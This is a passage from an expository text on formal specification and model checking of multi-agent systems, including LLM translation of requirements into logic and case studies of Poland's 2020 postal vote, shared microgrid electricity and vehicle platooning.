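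The last row shows a different weakness. Infecting a voting machine scores lower than voting because the measure counts how hard the plan is to remember, not how hard the actions are. *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by making each action use a set amount of the agent's fixed supply of resources. It also lets statements such as "at a safe distance" be true to a degree between 0 and 1.

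Lowering the limit k makes the requirement that a voter be able to check her vote stricter, because the procedure has to be simpler, but it weakens the receipt-freeness requirement, because the formula then rules out only simple attacks. An analyst who uses the same small k for both assumes that a criminal organisation can plan no better than a voter.

### Chance and obligation

Some requirements allow for occasional failure. Probabilistic logic writes them with a threshold:

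P≥0.99 [F≤30 decided(c)]

In words, this means "With a probability of at least 99%, the office decides claim c within thirty days." Such probabilistic requirements suit language-model agents, whose behaviour varies from run to run, but researchers have seldom used them for these agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies, only one of which is based on probabilistic methods.

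The strength of a requirement depends on what its probability refers to. "Every claim has at least a 99.5% chance of a correct decision" is much stronger than "at least 99.5% of decisions are correct". The office that miscounts student grants satisfies only the second requirement.

A requirement can also combine probability with strategy. If the river is at its normal level, the formula ⟨⟨company 1⟩⟩ P≥0.5 [X better] is true, because company 1 can ensure at least a 50% chance of better water at the next step by treating its wastewater, whatever the other company does.

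Normative logic deals with duties and permissions. O φ means that φ ought to be the case, and ¬O¬φ, "there is no duty to avoid φ", means that φ is permitted. Unlike G φ, O φ can be true while φ is false, and much of the law needs this because it regulates what happens after a breach. Suppose the office must decide within thirty days and must pay interest if it is late:

O (on time(c)) ∧ (late(c) → O (interest(c)))

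In words, this means "The office ought to decide claim c on time, and if it is late, it ought to pay interest." If an engineer wrote the first duty as a temporal formula that every run must satisfy, no permitted run would contain a late decision, and the rule about interest would never apply. The definition of permission suits citizens, who may generally do whatever the law doesn't forbid, but not public offices, which in many legal systems may act only where the law gives them the power.

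### How a specification goes wrong

The most common fault in stated requirements is probably omission. The Polish procedure identified postal voters by their national identification number, assuming that the number is secret, which it hardly ever is. A formula requiring every accepted envelope to carry the right number would hold even if a relative, rather than the voter, had filled in the envelope.

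In *MAGS*, Wu, Roberts and colleagues (2026) measured how omissions in formal descriptions affect software security. In their system, language models write formal descriptions of what library functions do, then produce programs with machine-checked proofs that they are safe according to those descriptions. All 100 small terminal programs received a proof, but only 82 passed independent security tests. The failures were concentrated in faults involving privileged access and simultaneous operations, whose effects the descriptions did not fully cover.

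Requirements can also conflict. Suppose the office must decide every complete claim within thirty days, and must never decide before the employer has confirmed the claimant's income:

G (complete(c) → F≤30 decided(c))

G (decided(c) → confirmed(c))

The office can meet the first requirement by deciding at once and the second by never deciding, but it has no strategy that guarantees both, because the employer may not reply. A search for contradictions would not reveal this, since both formulas are true on any run where the employer answers promptly. Instead, we need to check whether ⟨⟨office⟩⟩ (first ∧ second) is true, which requires ATL*, an extension of ATL that allows several temporal requirements under one strategy. One remedy is to let the office decide on payslips alone after 25 days.

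The third fault is vacuous truth. In logic, "if φ then ψ" is true whenever φ is false. That is why an office that never pays anybody satisfies the payment rule. Suppose a careful engineer notices this and adds a duty to pay:

G ((approved(c) ∧ verified(c)) → F paid(c))

Here verified(c) means that the office has verified the claimant's bank details. An office that decides every claim but never verifies any bank details still satisfies this formula and both original requirements, but pays no one. One safeguard is to check that the condition can occur, using E F (approved(c) ∧ verified(c)), but a single run is enough to make that formula true. It is better to replace verified(c) with a condition that the office doesn't control, such as the claimant having supplied correct bank details.

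The same thing happened in Wu and colleagues' robot experiments. All 20 robot-arm programs had safety proofs and passed a separate collision check, but at first none did its job as well as its original version. The agents repairing the programs often removed movements that were hard to prove safe. When the researchers also had the agents work towards a definition of success for each task, 11 of the 20 programs kept their function, and all 20 remained safe.

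Experts make such mistakes too. Jamroga and colleagues first write the voter's ability to verify her vote as ⟨⟨voter⟩⟩≤k F (check succeeded ∨ error signalled), then point out that a voter could satisfy this formula by signalling an error without checking anything. Their better version is ⟨⟨voter⟩⟩≤k F (check succeeded ∨ check failed).

They also suggest a variant of receipt-freeness, on the grounds that a coercer needs only to notice disobedience:

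⋀ᵢ ¬⟨⟨coercer, voter⟩⟩≤k G ((end ∧ ¬votedᵢ) → K_coercer ¬votedᵢ)

They do not mention that the voter can make the part after G true by voting for i, because ¬votedᵢ is then false when voting ends. The coercer has learned nothing in this case. Any system that lets the voter reliably vote for i with a plan of complexity k or less would therefore fail this test, however secret its ballots. Taking the voter out of the coalition removes the problem, but the formula then covers only coercion and not the sale of votes.

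### From ordinary language to formulas

Few people can write such formulas, so researchers have tried to have language models translate ordinary sentences. These translations can look right when they are wrong. In an early test, *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) had models translate descriptions of simple tasks, such as stacking blocks, into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. Of the problems that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% were well formed and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% were equivalent to the task described. The best model with extra training for this translation, Google's Gemma 2 27B, reached 34.2%. Some errors were about form rather than meaning, since the models often added object types that the planning domain did not use.

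Those figures are now out of date, although Dantas and colleagues still rely on them to conclude that specification is the bottleneck. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on 60 problems with the small model GPT-4.1 mini, which could revise each answer twice. It got the meaning right in 26.7% of cases, or 41.7% when the prompt included a worked example. On another collection with the same three kinds of task, it scored 84.2% without an example. The score was probably higher because the second collection's descriptions list every fact, whereas many of Planetarium's summarise, as people usually do when they state requirements, with phrases such as "all blocks are in a single tower".

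Rosa and colleagues also had software check whether each problem was well formed and solvable, and a language model check whether it was faithful to the description. In the run without an example, 30% of the problems passed every check but did not match the reference version. Some of these may still be correct, because one task can have several correct encodings. But when the researchers inspected 24 outputs by hand, 3 of the 12 that the checking model had accepted were unfaithful, and 8 of the 12 it had rejected were fine. Results with the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were broadly similar, with problems often accepted but matching the reference less reliably.

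Results for ATL are better. Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, had experts write 1,100 sentences and the matching formulas, then tested models on 218 of them. GPT-5.4 got 69.4% right without examples and 85.6% with them. A small open-weight model with extra training reached 84.4%, which is statistically indistinguishable from 85.6%. An organisation with confidential requirements can run such a model on its own computers. Even so, if each translation had an independent 85.6% chance of being right, an office with 20 requirements would have about a 4% chance of getting all of them translated correctly.

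Real requirements may be harder to translate than these test sentences. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) found that success rates fall as sentences get longer and temporal operators nest more deeply. A translator should also detect when the formal language cannot express a requirement. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) tests this with 90 goals, 45 of which are inexpressible.

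Stronger models have come out since these tests and will probably translate better, but some sentences have no single right translation. Aruta and colleagues include "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area", which may mean that each rover can manage this alone or that they can manage it together. In the benefits office, "every caseworker can stop an unlawful payment" has the same two readings:

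⟨⟨caseworker 1⟩⟩ G lawful ∧ ⟨⟨caseworker 2⟩⟩ G lawful

⟨⟨caseworker 1, caseworker 2⟩⟩ G lawful

Under the first reading, one honest caseworker is enough, while under the second, both may have to act. If a translator picks a reading without asking, its choice determines how the office guards against corruption.

If a requirement is translated into the wrong formula, a checking program can work correctly and still give false assurance. Suppose the translator turns "no payment without a positive decision" into "if the office has paid a claim, it has approved some claim by the same person". The program then checks the office that approved a woman's heating claim but paid her housing claim. It correctly reports that the office satisfies this formula, and the manager receives a certificate that no payment happens without a positive decision. The fault remains, and people now have less reason to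 look for it.

People usually notice when a formula is too strict, because the checker produces a counterexample and somebody sees that the run was harmless. A formula that is too lenient produces no counterexample, so the best defence is to test the formula on example runs, including ones it should reject. The heating and housing case would expose the bad translation immediately. Wu and colleagues did something similar by requiring each set of formal descriptions to accept three safe programs and reject three unsafe ones, but six examples were too few to reveal the gaps behind the 18 security failures. People who don't read logic can also help. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) has the model explain which part of the sentence each part of the formula expresses, and discusses a tool that draws formulas as timelines.

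### Who decides the specification

Laws often leave terms open. A benefits law may forbid penalties for claimants who had "good reason" to miss an appointment, without listing the reasons. If an engineer defines good reason as having a hospital record, the formula is precise, but the engineer has narrowed the law, and a claimant whose child was ill loses money. The alternative is to leave the judgement to a person:

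G ((missed(c) ∧ good reason(c)) → ¬penalised(c))

A caseworker decides whether good reason(c) is true, and the formula governs only what follows from that.

Writing a specification for a public system is partly rule-making, so the body with legal authority over the rule should make the final decision, not the vendor, which gains from a formula that its product satisfies easily. To keep ministers and legislators who cannot read temporal logic from simply approving whatever the experts give them, engineers can show them runs that a proposed formula allows or forbids and ask whether each result is acceptable. Claimants' organisations and courts can judge these runs too if the office publishes the specification.

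Some requirements, most clearly fairness, cannot be formalised without making a contested choice. Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups claim a benefit, and 600 are eligible in group A and 300 in group B. In both groups, the eligibility agent refuses 10% of eligible claimants and approves 10% of ineligible ones.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims approved | 58% | 34% |
| Eligible claimants refused | 10% | 10% |
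| Ineligible claimants approved | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals that are wrong | 14.3% | 4.5% |
| Approvals that are wrong | 6.9% | 20.6% |

The agent's error rates are the same for both groups, but a refusal is about three times as likely to be wrong in group A, and an approval about three times as likely to be wrong in group B. Better engineering cannot make the groups equal on all five rows while their eligibility rates differ. If the error rates and approval rates were both the same across groups, the agent would have to approve eligible and ineligible people at the same rate. Its decisions would then carry no information about who is eligible, and the last two rows would still differ because the groups' eligibility rates differ.

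Each row can be written as a probabilistic formula and checked, but logic doesn't determine which one to require. An eligible claimant may care most about the second row and an auditor about the last. Somebody also has to choose which groups to compare and how large a difference to tolerate. These are political decisions, and the specification should record who made them and why.

Voting involves similar choices. Jamroga and colleagues present their formula as only one possible way to formalise receipt-freeness, and Belardinelli and colleagues mention various informal ideas of coercion resistance in the literature. The limit k is also contestable. A checking procedure that is simple enough for most voters may be too complicated for some voters with disabilities, and Victoria intended vVote partly for them. Outsiders need time to raise such points before the rules take effect. Poland published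 the rules for its 2020 postal vote on 2 and 3 June, less than four weeks before the election on 28 June.

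## Model checking: examining every possible run

A model checker is a program that takes a formula and a model of a system, examines every state the model can reach, and reports whether the formula holds. If it doesn't hold, the checker usually returns a counterexample, which is a specific run that violates the formula. Unlike testing, which tries some runs of the real system, model checking covers all the runs of a simplified description of it.

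### A rejected claim that gets paid

Suppose the benefits office keeps a record of every claim, but the payment agent works through a queue of copies because looking up each record again would slow it down. To build a model, an engineer lists what each agent can do with a single claim:

- The eligibility agent can approve or reject a pending claim. Until the office pays, it can also reverse an approval, for instance because a late payslip shows that the claimant earns too much.
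- The payment agent can copy an approved claim into its queue, and it can pay any claim in its queue.

The checker combines these descriptions. The record can be pending, approved or rejected, and the payment agent can be idle, hold a copy or have paid, which makes nine joint states. Two of them never occur, because the payment agent doesn't copy pending claims. The other seven are:

| State | Record | Payment agent | Possible next states |
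|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | Pending | Idle | 2 (approve), 3 (reject) |
| 2 | Approved | Idle | 3 (reverse), 4 (copy) |
| 3 | Rejected | Idle | None |
| 4 | Approved | Holds a copy | 5 (reverse), 6 (pay) |
| 5 | Rejected | Holds a copy | 7 (pay) |
| 6 | Approved | Has paid | None |
| 7 | Rejected | Has paid | None |

The payment rule is G (paid → approved). State 7 violates it, so the checker starts with the other six states and repeatedly removes any state with a move that leads out of the set. It removes state 5 first, because state 5 leads to state 7. It then removes state 4, which leads to state 5, followed by state 2 and then state 1. The rule is sure to hold only from the two remaining states, 3 and 6. The starting state is not one of them, so the system does not satisfy the rule.

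Following the removals backwards gives the counterexample 1, 2, 4, 5, 7. The eligibility agent approves the claim, the payment agent copies it, the eligibility agent reverses the approval, and the payment agent pays from its outdated copy. A tester would see this only if a reversal happened to arrive while the claim was in the queue.

One fix is to have the payment agent reread the record before paying and discard its copy if the claim is no longer approved. State 5 then leads to state 3, and nothing leads to state 7. The checker removes no further states and reports that the property holds. But this model treats rereading and paying as a single step. If the real program sends the money half a second after rereading the record, the model needs another state in between, and a reversal at that point produces the same fault. To prevent this, the office would have to lock the record from the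 rereading until the payment goes out.

A counterexample to a liveness property has to be infinite, and in a finite model it is a run that ends in an endless loop, such as one in which the eligibility agent keeps turning to newer claims. Engineers often exclude unreasonable loops with a fairness assumption, and the result can depend on which assumption they choose. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, give the example of a train that asks a controller for permission to pass a gate. If the controller may refuse forever, the train can't guarantee that it gets through. Requiring the controller to grant requests that stay open without interruption doesn't help, because every refusal closes the request. The train can guarantee passage if the controller must eventually grant a request that is made again and again. An overloaded office might not satisfy either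 assumption.

The answer can also be "unknown". A checker that is short of memory may examine only the first n steps of each run. The faulty payment takes four steps, so a search limited to three would miss it and should report "unknown" rather than "yes". Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability*, therefore let formulas take truth values besides true and false, and show that each added value requires only slightly more computation.

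### Computing what a group can force

The same method works for strategic ability. To find out where a group A can bring about a goal whatever the others do, written ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F goal, the algorithm of Alur and colleagues works backwards:

1. Start with the set of goal states.
2. Add every state from which the members of A can choose actions that lead into the set at the next step, whatever the others choose.
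3. Repeat the second step until it adds nothing new.

In symbols, with S for the current set, the second step adds:

Pre(A, S) = {q : A has a joint action at q such that, for every action of the others, the next state is in S}

Suppose the water quality in the example of the two companies on the river has three levels: poor, normal and clean. For both companies together, the set starts as {clean}. If both treat their wastewater, normal water becomes clean, so the first round adds the normal level. The second round adds the poor level for the same reason, so together the companies can get clean water from any starting level. For company 1 alone, the set also starts as {clean}, but the other company can discharge raw wastewater, and normal water might then get worse, so the first round adds nothing and the algorithm stops.

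For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ G safe, the algorithm starts with all the safe states and removes those from which group A cannot force the next state to be in the set. The check of the payment rule was the special case in which the group has no members, so every move is treated as a move by agents outside the group.

Each round adds or removes at least one state, so there are never more rounds than states. Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2023) report in *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them* that the problem is P-complete in the size of the model. This means that the running time grows only as a fixed power of the number of states, though the problem is among the hardest that can be solved in such time. Checking the richer logic ATL* takes doubly exponential time, so even a moderately long formula can be impractical to check.

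### When agents cannot see everything

This algorithm assumes that every member of the group sees the whole state. In the earlier example, the claimant may tick only one of two boxes and doesn't know which is right. In each of her two possible situations, one of the ticks leads to payment, so the algorithm would add both situations and wrongly conclude that she can get the benefit. She can't tell the situations apart, so any strategy she can follow must prescribe the same tick in both.

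Her choice in one state therefore restricts her choice in another, possibly distant, state, so an algorithm can no longer build up the answer one step at a time. In the worst case, most methods have to go through the possible strategies. Even without memory, an agent with three possible actions in each of 20 situations it can tell apart has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, strategies. The problem for agents without memory is Δ₂ᴾ-complete. A computer could solve it in a reasonable time if it had instant answers to search problems such as "does a strategy with this property exist?", but those searches are slow.

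Memory makes model checking harder, because an agent that remembers everything can respond differently to every history, and there are infinitely many histories. For groups with partial information and perfect memory, no program can give the right answer in every case. Researchers had repeated this result for years, relying on unpublished work by Mihalis Yannakakis, before Dima and Ţiplea (2011) published a formal proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*.

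The proof uses Turing machines, which are mathematical models of a computer with an unlimited tape. No program can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever stop. Dima and Ţiplea convert any Turing machine into a game with finitely many states and three agents, two of whom form a team. Many histories are possible at each moment, and the proof uses them side by side to represent the cells of the tape. One team member can't distinguish certain histories from their neighbours on one side, and the other can't distinguish them from their neighbours on the other side. Each member must act the same way in histories that look the same to it, so the team's actions carry information from one cell to the next, as the machine does when it moves along its tape. Any departure from the machine's program leads to an error. The team can avoid errors forever if and only if the machine never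 stops, so a program that could check ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ G ok in every game could also determine whether any Turing machine stops, which is impossible.

| What the agents see and remember | Difficulty of checking ATL |
|---|---|
| Everything | P-complete |
| Part of the state, no memory | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Part of the state, perfect memory, one agent | EXPTIME-complete (time exponential in the size of the model) |
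| Part of the state, perfect memory, a group | Undecidable |

Undecidability rules out a method that works for every system, but many particular systems can still be checked. Real agents also have limited memory, which helps, although a large limit leaves far too many strategies to try. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018) proved in *Decidability results for ATL∗ with imperfect information and perfect recall* that the problem becomes decidable when the agents' information is nested, meaning that the agents can be ranked so that each sees everything the next one sees. An office fits this pattern if its eligibility agent sees everything its payment agent sees, but not if each has information the other lacks.

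Another approach is to settle for a strategy that is good but not perfect. Jamroga and Kurpiewski first compute a strategy as if the agent saw everything, then repeatedly change it to remove cases where it prescribes different actions in situations that look the same to the agent. On models where few states look alike to the agent, this sometimes produced a perfect strategy after other methods had failed. In a security check, however, an attacker's strategy could exist even if this method failed to find one.

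### State explosion

Ten agents with ten states each have up to 10¹⁰, or ten billion, joint states. A checker that handles a million states a second would need nearly three hours to check them all, and about 40 gigabytes of memory even with very compact storage. Two more agents raise the maximum to a trillion states, which would take about 12 days and about five terabytes. Doubling the computer's speed and memory wouldn't be enough to add one more agent.

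Data also increases the number of states. Storing each claimant's income to the nearest euro, up to 100,000 euros, multiplies the number of states by about 100,000 for every claimant. There are three main remedies, and engineers often combine them.

**Partial-order reduction** avoids checking the same events in different orders. If two agents take ten steps each on different claims and neither affects the other, their steps can occur in 184,756 orders. Together these orders pass through 121 joint states, and they all end in the same state. If the formula doesn't depend on the order, the checker can follow a single run with 21 states. The reduction is automatic, but it saves little when agents constantly affect one another.

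**Abstraction** merges states that differ only in details irrelevant to the formula. For the payment rule, the model could replace the exact income with "above the limit" or "below the limit". If the merged model allows every run of the detailed one, any safety property that holds in the merged model also holds in the detailed one. The merged model may also allow extra runs, so when it produces a counterexample, somebody has to check whether the detailed model also allows it.

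**Assume-guarantee reasoning** checks each agent against a summary of the rest of the system. *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* gives a rule for groups of agents. A group can achieve its whole goal if each agent can achieve its share whenever the other agents behave as the summary allows, and if the other agents do behave that way.

The rule never confirms a false claim, but it can fail to confirm a true one. *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* gives the example of two trains that share a tunnel. By taking turns, they can together ensure that each passes through again and again. But neither can guarantee its own passage alone, because the other might block it forever, so the rule doesn't apply. A second version of the rule lets engineers treat several agents as one unit. This always works if the unit contains the entire group, but then it may not make the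 checking any easier.

### Measured gains

STV is an experimental tool for checking strategic ability, developed mainly by researchers in Poland and Luxembourg. In *STV+AGR*, Kurpiewski, Mikulski and Jamroga (2022) added assume-guarantee reasoning to the tool and tested it on a small voting model. Each voter picks one of two candidates, then tells a coercer how she voted or refuses to, and the coercer decides whether to punish her. The tool generates the summary automatically by combining the agents closest to the voter and leaving out most of their variables. The times below are for an approximate method that can return "unknown", but here it gave a definite yes whenever it finished.

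| Voters | States in the whole model | Time | States with a summary | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 529 | Under 0.1 s | 161 | Under 0.1 s |
| 3 | 12,167 | 0.8 s | 1,127 | Under 0.1 s |
| 4 | About 280,000 | Out of memory | 7,889 | 0.8 s |
| 5 | Out of memory | – | About 55,000 | 11 s |

Each extra voter multiplies the number of states by 23 in the whole model and by 7 in the reduced one. This is a large gain, but both models still grow exponentially. At the same rates, ten voters would give about 41 trillion states in the whole model and 930 million in the reduced one. The formula was also easy to satisfy, because it requires only that the first voter can ensure she is never punished unless she voted for candidate 1, and she can do that by voting for candidate 1. The experiment therefore provides evidence about speed but little about coercion.

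*Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* tested the method on factory robots that must deliver a package without running out of energy. With three robots in the larger of two settings, the whole model did not fit in memory, but checking the reduced version, which had 440,000 states, took 58 seconds and returned a yes. With four robots, the check ran out of time even on the reduced version. The researchers had also guessed that the first robot could deliver a package alone, so they gave the others the simple task of preserving their energy. Dividing the goal this way takes some understanding of the system, and a poor guess can leave the checker without an answer.

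*STV+Reductions* (Kurpiewski, Pazderski and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier extension of the tool that performs partial-order reduction and checks whether a smaller, handmade model is equivalent to the original for a given group. The check is fairly quick, but building the smaller model automatically is at least as hard as the original problem. The paper reports no speed measurements and describes the verification of voting systems as not yet practical for anything beyond toy models.

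### Poland's 2020 postal vote

The Polish presidential election of 2020 was the first in which every voter in the country could vote by post. *Verification of the Socio-Technical Aspects of Voting* models the postal vote using voters, municipal offices, electoral commissions and a clock that enforces the deadlines. A voter applies to the municipal office at least 12 days before the election. The office checks the register and sends a package with a stamped ballot, a voting card and two envelopes. The voter marks the ballot, seals it in the inner envelope, signs the card, and returns both in the outer envelope. The commission checks the contents and counts the vote.

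The researchers then added mistakes to the model. A voter may write to the wrong office, leave an envelope unsealed, put the cross in the wrong place or forget to sign the card. In some experiments, the municipal office may also send out ballots without a valid stamp. The model leaves out postal workers and outside attackers, so it can't show whether somebody could steal packages in transit.

They checked three requirements with Uppaal, a widely used model checker:

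- *The commissions never receive more valid ballots than the offices sent packages.* This held in every check that finished.
- *The tally correctly includes every vote that a voter casts.* This failed in the detailed model, but it held once the researchers assumed that the voter in question makes no mistakes. The failures therefore come from voters' own errors, such as an unsigned card.
- *A municipal office has no strategy for removing the votes for a particular candidate.* This failed.

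Uppaal cannot check strategic formulas, so the researchers replaced the formula about removing votes with two temporal ones. The office certainly has a strategy if the unwelcome candidate's votes disappear on every run, and certainly has none if they disappear on no run. The votes disappeared on some runs but not on others, which left the question open. The researchers then wrote a strategy into the model by hand, in which the office sends a ballot with an invalid stamp to everyone who prefers that candidate. With this strategy, the votes disappeared on every run, so the office can remove them.

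People thought of the attack, and the checker confirmed that nothing else in the modelled procedure would stop it. The attack also requires the office to know whom each voter prefers. A real office would rarely know this, but it could send invalid ballots to districts where the candidate is popular. The study gives no evidence that anyone sent out the real ballots with photocopied stamps in order to remove votes.

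The model scaled badly. With one office, one commission and one candidate, checking the first requirement took 0.07 seconds for one voter and 5 seconds for two, and with three voters the laptop ran out of memory. The largest detailed model that the study highlights has two voters, one office, three commissions and three candidates, and checking it took 496 seconds and 2.8 gigabytes. The researchers then used abstraction to remove the candidates' names and merge all the ways of spoiling a ballot into a single entry, "invalid". The same check then took 9.5 seconds and 57 megabytes, and models with three voters could be checked. Even so, with one office, one commission and one candidate, the time for the reduced model rose from 0.07 seconds for one voter to 1 second for two and 80 seconds for three, so a faster computer alone would not make it possible to check a model with as many voters as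 a real election.

Three voters are very few for a national election, which weakens the positive results but not the attack. The attack needs only one office and a voter whose ballot it can invalidate, so it is just as possible with millions of voters. But a check with three voters does not rule out a fault that needs four, unless somebody proves that three are enough to reveal every fault of that kind. The study leaves that proof for future work and notes that some known attacks on voting systems do need three voters.

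### Households that share electricity

The postal vote was checked for abuse by an official, but in other systems the ordinary participants may have reasons to break the rules. Chen, Forejt and colleagues studied a neighbourhood that shares locally generated electricity in *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems*. The cost of running a job, such as a load of washing, for one time step equals the number of jobs running at the time, so one job costs 1, and two jobs cost 2 each, or 4 in total.

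Hildmann and Saffre had proposed a simple protocol in 2011 to avoid peaks in demand. If the cost is below an agreed limit, a household starts its job. Otherwise it starts the job only with a certain probability, and backs off if it doesn't start. In simulations, this reduced both peak demand and total cost if every household followed the protocol, but the simulations did not show whether a household would want to follow it.

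Chen and colleagues addressed this with a stochastic game, a model in which both players' choices and chance affect what happens next. Their tool, PRISM-games, computes the best average result that a group can guarantee. It does this by taking the best option for the group at each member's choice, the worst at each outsider's choice, and the probability-weighted average wherever chance decides.

In a made-up example, a household gets a value of 0.5 if it starts a job now. If it waits, it has a 30% chance of getting 1 and otherwise gets nothing, for an average of 0.3. The household does better by starting, whatever the protocol prescribes. Now suppose a manager may cancel the job. The tool calculates the worst case, in which starting is worth 0, so waiting becomes the better choice.

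The real model covers three days of 16 time steps each and between two and seven households. Each household's value in a time step is the number of its jobs running divided by their cost. If only one job is running, its owner gets 1. If a second household then starts a job, each gets 0.5, so the newcomer gains at its neighbour's expense. Although the protocol works for households that follow it, the checker found that a single household or a small group could guarantee itself more by ignoring the limit than any larger group could achieve by cooperating.

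Chen and colleagues then let the manager cancel one job per step whenever the cost exceeded the limit. With this change, full cooperation became the best option, and small groups could no longer guarantee themselves more by breaking the rule.

The code on PRISM's *Microgrid Demand Side Management* page gives some reason for caution about both results. A household that backs off loses its job instead of running it later, which probably makes following the protocol look less worthwhile than it would be in a real home. The manager may also cancel any running job, including one belonging to a household that followed the rule. Since the tool assumes the worst possible behaviour from outsiders, the result means that a rule-breaker can't count on a gain. If the manager cancelled jobs at random, a rule-breaker might still gain on average. A neighbourhood that adopted this penalty would need to specify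 whose job the manager cancels and then check the system again.

Size was a problem here too, and Chen and colleagues could not analyse more than seven households. The model grew from 5,302 states with two households to 6.2 million with seven. Computing the seven-household case took about 16 minutes on a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory, according to PRISM. A real neighbourhood has many more households, and the incentive to break the rule might be weaker or stronger there.

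Later work offers alternatives to the penalty. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2015) uses the same energy model to compute restrictions that apply to a selfish household only where necessary. Version 3.0 of PRISM-games can also search for equilibria, in which no player gains by changing only its own strategy. This is often a more realistic test of self-interest, because neighbours usually want cheap electricity for themselves and aren't trying to make it expensive for others. Assuming that outsiders do their worst is more suitable for fraud or election tampering.

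### Whether the model matches the system

A model checker's result applies only to the model it checks. If the model omits something the real system can do, the checker may report that a property holds when the real system can violate it, and further computation on the same model will not reveal the error. An office that relies on the result therefore needs separate evidence that the model is faithful to the system.

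Engineers can compare the model with the office's own logs, since every recorded run should correspond to a run of the model. If the log shows a claim going from "rejected" back to "approved", which the seven-state model doesn't allow, the model is wrong and the engineers have to extend it and repeat the check. Logs only contain what has already happened, so caseworkers and programmers should also go through the model and look for missing moves. The researchers on the Polish study chose Uppaal partly because it displays each agent as a diagram, which makes it easier to see whether the model is the one they intended. Engineers can also try to reproduce counterexamples in a test copy of the office. If they can reproduce one, they have found a real fault, and if they can't, they have found an error in the model.

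When checking safety properties, it is safer for a model to allow too much behavior than too little. The seven-state model lets the eligibility agent approve or reject any pending claim for any reason. The result for the payment rule therefore applies to a language-model agent as well as a classical one, provided that the office's software limits the agent to those moves. An agent that could also write directly to the payment queue would fall outside the model. Checking this model can't establish whether the agent's decisions are lawful, because the model includes neither the claimant's circumstances nor the rules for judging them.

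## Proving properties of decision programs, physical control and supporting code

Checking a program directly is one way to avoid a mismatch between the program and its model. Most model checkers require the system to be translated into their own input language. Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, notes that people do this at least partly by hand, which takes expertise and doesn't guarantee that the new model matches the agent. However, checking all the software in a vehicle directly is impractical because some of it, such as the code that finds a lane in a camera image, is large and has no exact specification.

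Engineers therefore put the high-level decisions into a small, readable program and verify the program itself. It receives statements such as "the gap is wide enough" and returns commands such as "change lane". A proof about the program shows which commands it gives in response to which statements. Engineers need separate evidence that the statements are true and that the vehicle carries out the commands.

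### A platoon of vehicles

Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, applied this design to a platoon, a line of vehicles in which a professional drives the first and the others follow automatically. In each following vehicle, control programs handle speed and steering. An abstraction agent turns their sensor readings into simple statements, and a decision agent built on beliefs, desires and intentions uses these to choose what to do. A vehicle joins in the middle of the platoon as follows:

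1. It asks the leader for a place.
2. The leader tells the vehicle behind that place to open a gap of about 17 metres, then sends its agreement.
3. The joining vehicle's driver changes lanes by hand.
4. The agent switches on automatic speed control, and then automatic steering once the vehicle ahead is less than 20 metres away.
5. The agent reports to the leader, which tells the vehicle behind to close up to the normal distance of about five metres.

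The researchers checked the decision agent's actual code with AJPF, a model checker for agent programs. One property was that a vehicle never starts to change lanes if it never believes that the leader has agreed. With B for "the agent believes":

(G (wants to join ∧ ¬B agreed)) → (G ¬starts lane change)

This formula covers only runs on which the agreement never arrives, but checking it also rules out a vehicle changing lanes early and receiving the agreement afterwards. The agent's decisions can't depend on messages it hasn't yet received. If its program ever started a lane change early, it would do the same on a run where the agreement never came, and the checker examines those runs too.

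AJPF tries every combination of messages and sensor reports, so checking one agent took about 12 hours. Checking several agents together was infeasible, and AJPF can't handle timing. The researchers therefore built a second model by hand for Uppaal, the tool used in the Polish postal vote study. This model has a leader and three other vehicles.

| | Agent program | Timed model |
|---|---|---|
| Represented in full | The code of one agent | Message exchange and the time that each manoeuvre takes |
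| Simplified | Messages and sensor reports, which have no timing | Agents, reduced to their inputs and outputs |
| Example of a property | No automatic steering until the agent believes the vehicle ahead is close enough | No agreement to join until the neighbouring vehicle has made room |
| Time to check | About 12 hours | Under 3 seconds |

A theorem combines the two results. Let A₁ and A₂ be two agents, V₁ and V₂ their vehicles and C the radio link, and let a prime mark a simplified version. The sign ∥ means "running together with" and ⊨ means "satisfies". If

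- V₁′ ∥ A₁ ∥ C′ ⊨ agent properties,
- V₂′ ∥ A₂ ∥ C′ ⊨ agent properties, and
- V₁ ∥ A₁′ ∥ C ∥ A₂′ ∥ V₂ ⊨ timing properties,

then the full system V₁ ∥ A₁ ∥ C ∥ A₂ ∥ V₂ satisfies both sets of properties.

The first two lines also hold for the full system because the simplified vehicle and radio allow every run that the detailed versions allow, as well as others. Each agent property also concerns only that agent's own beliefs and actions, so adding the other agent can't make it false. The third line holds because the agents compute so quickly that their timing doesn't matter. The theorem wouldn't cover a requirement that combines timing with an agent's beliefs, such as "within five seconds, the agent believes that it has permission".

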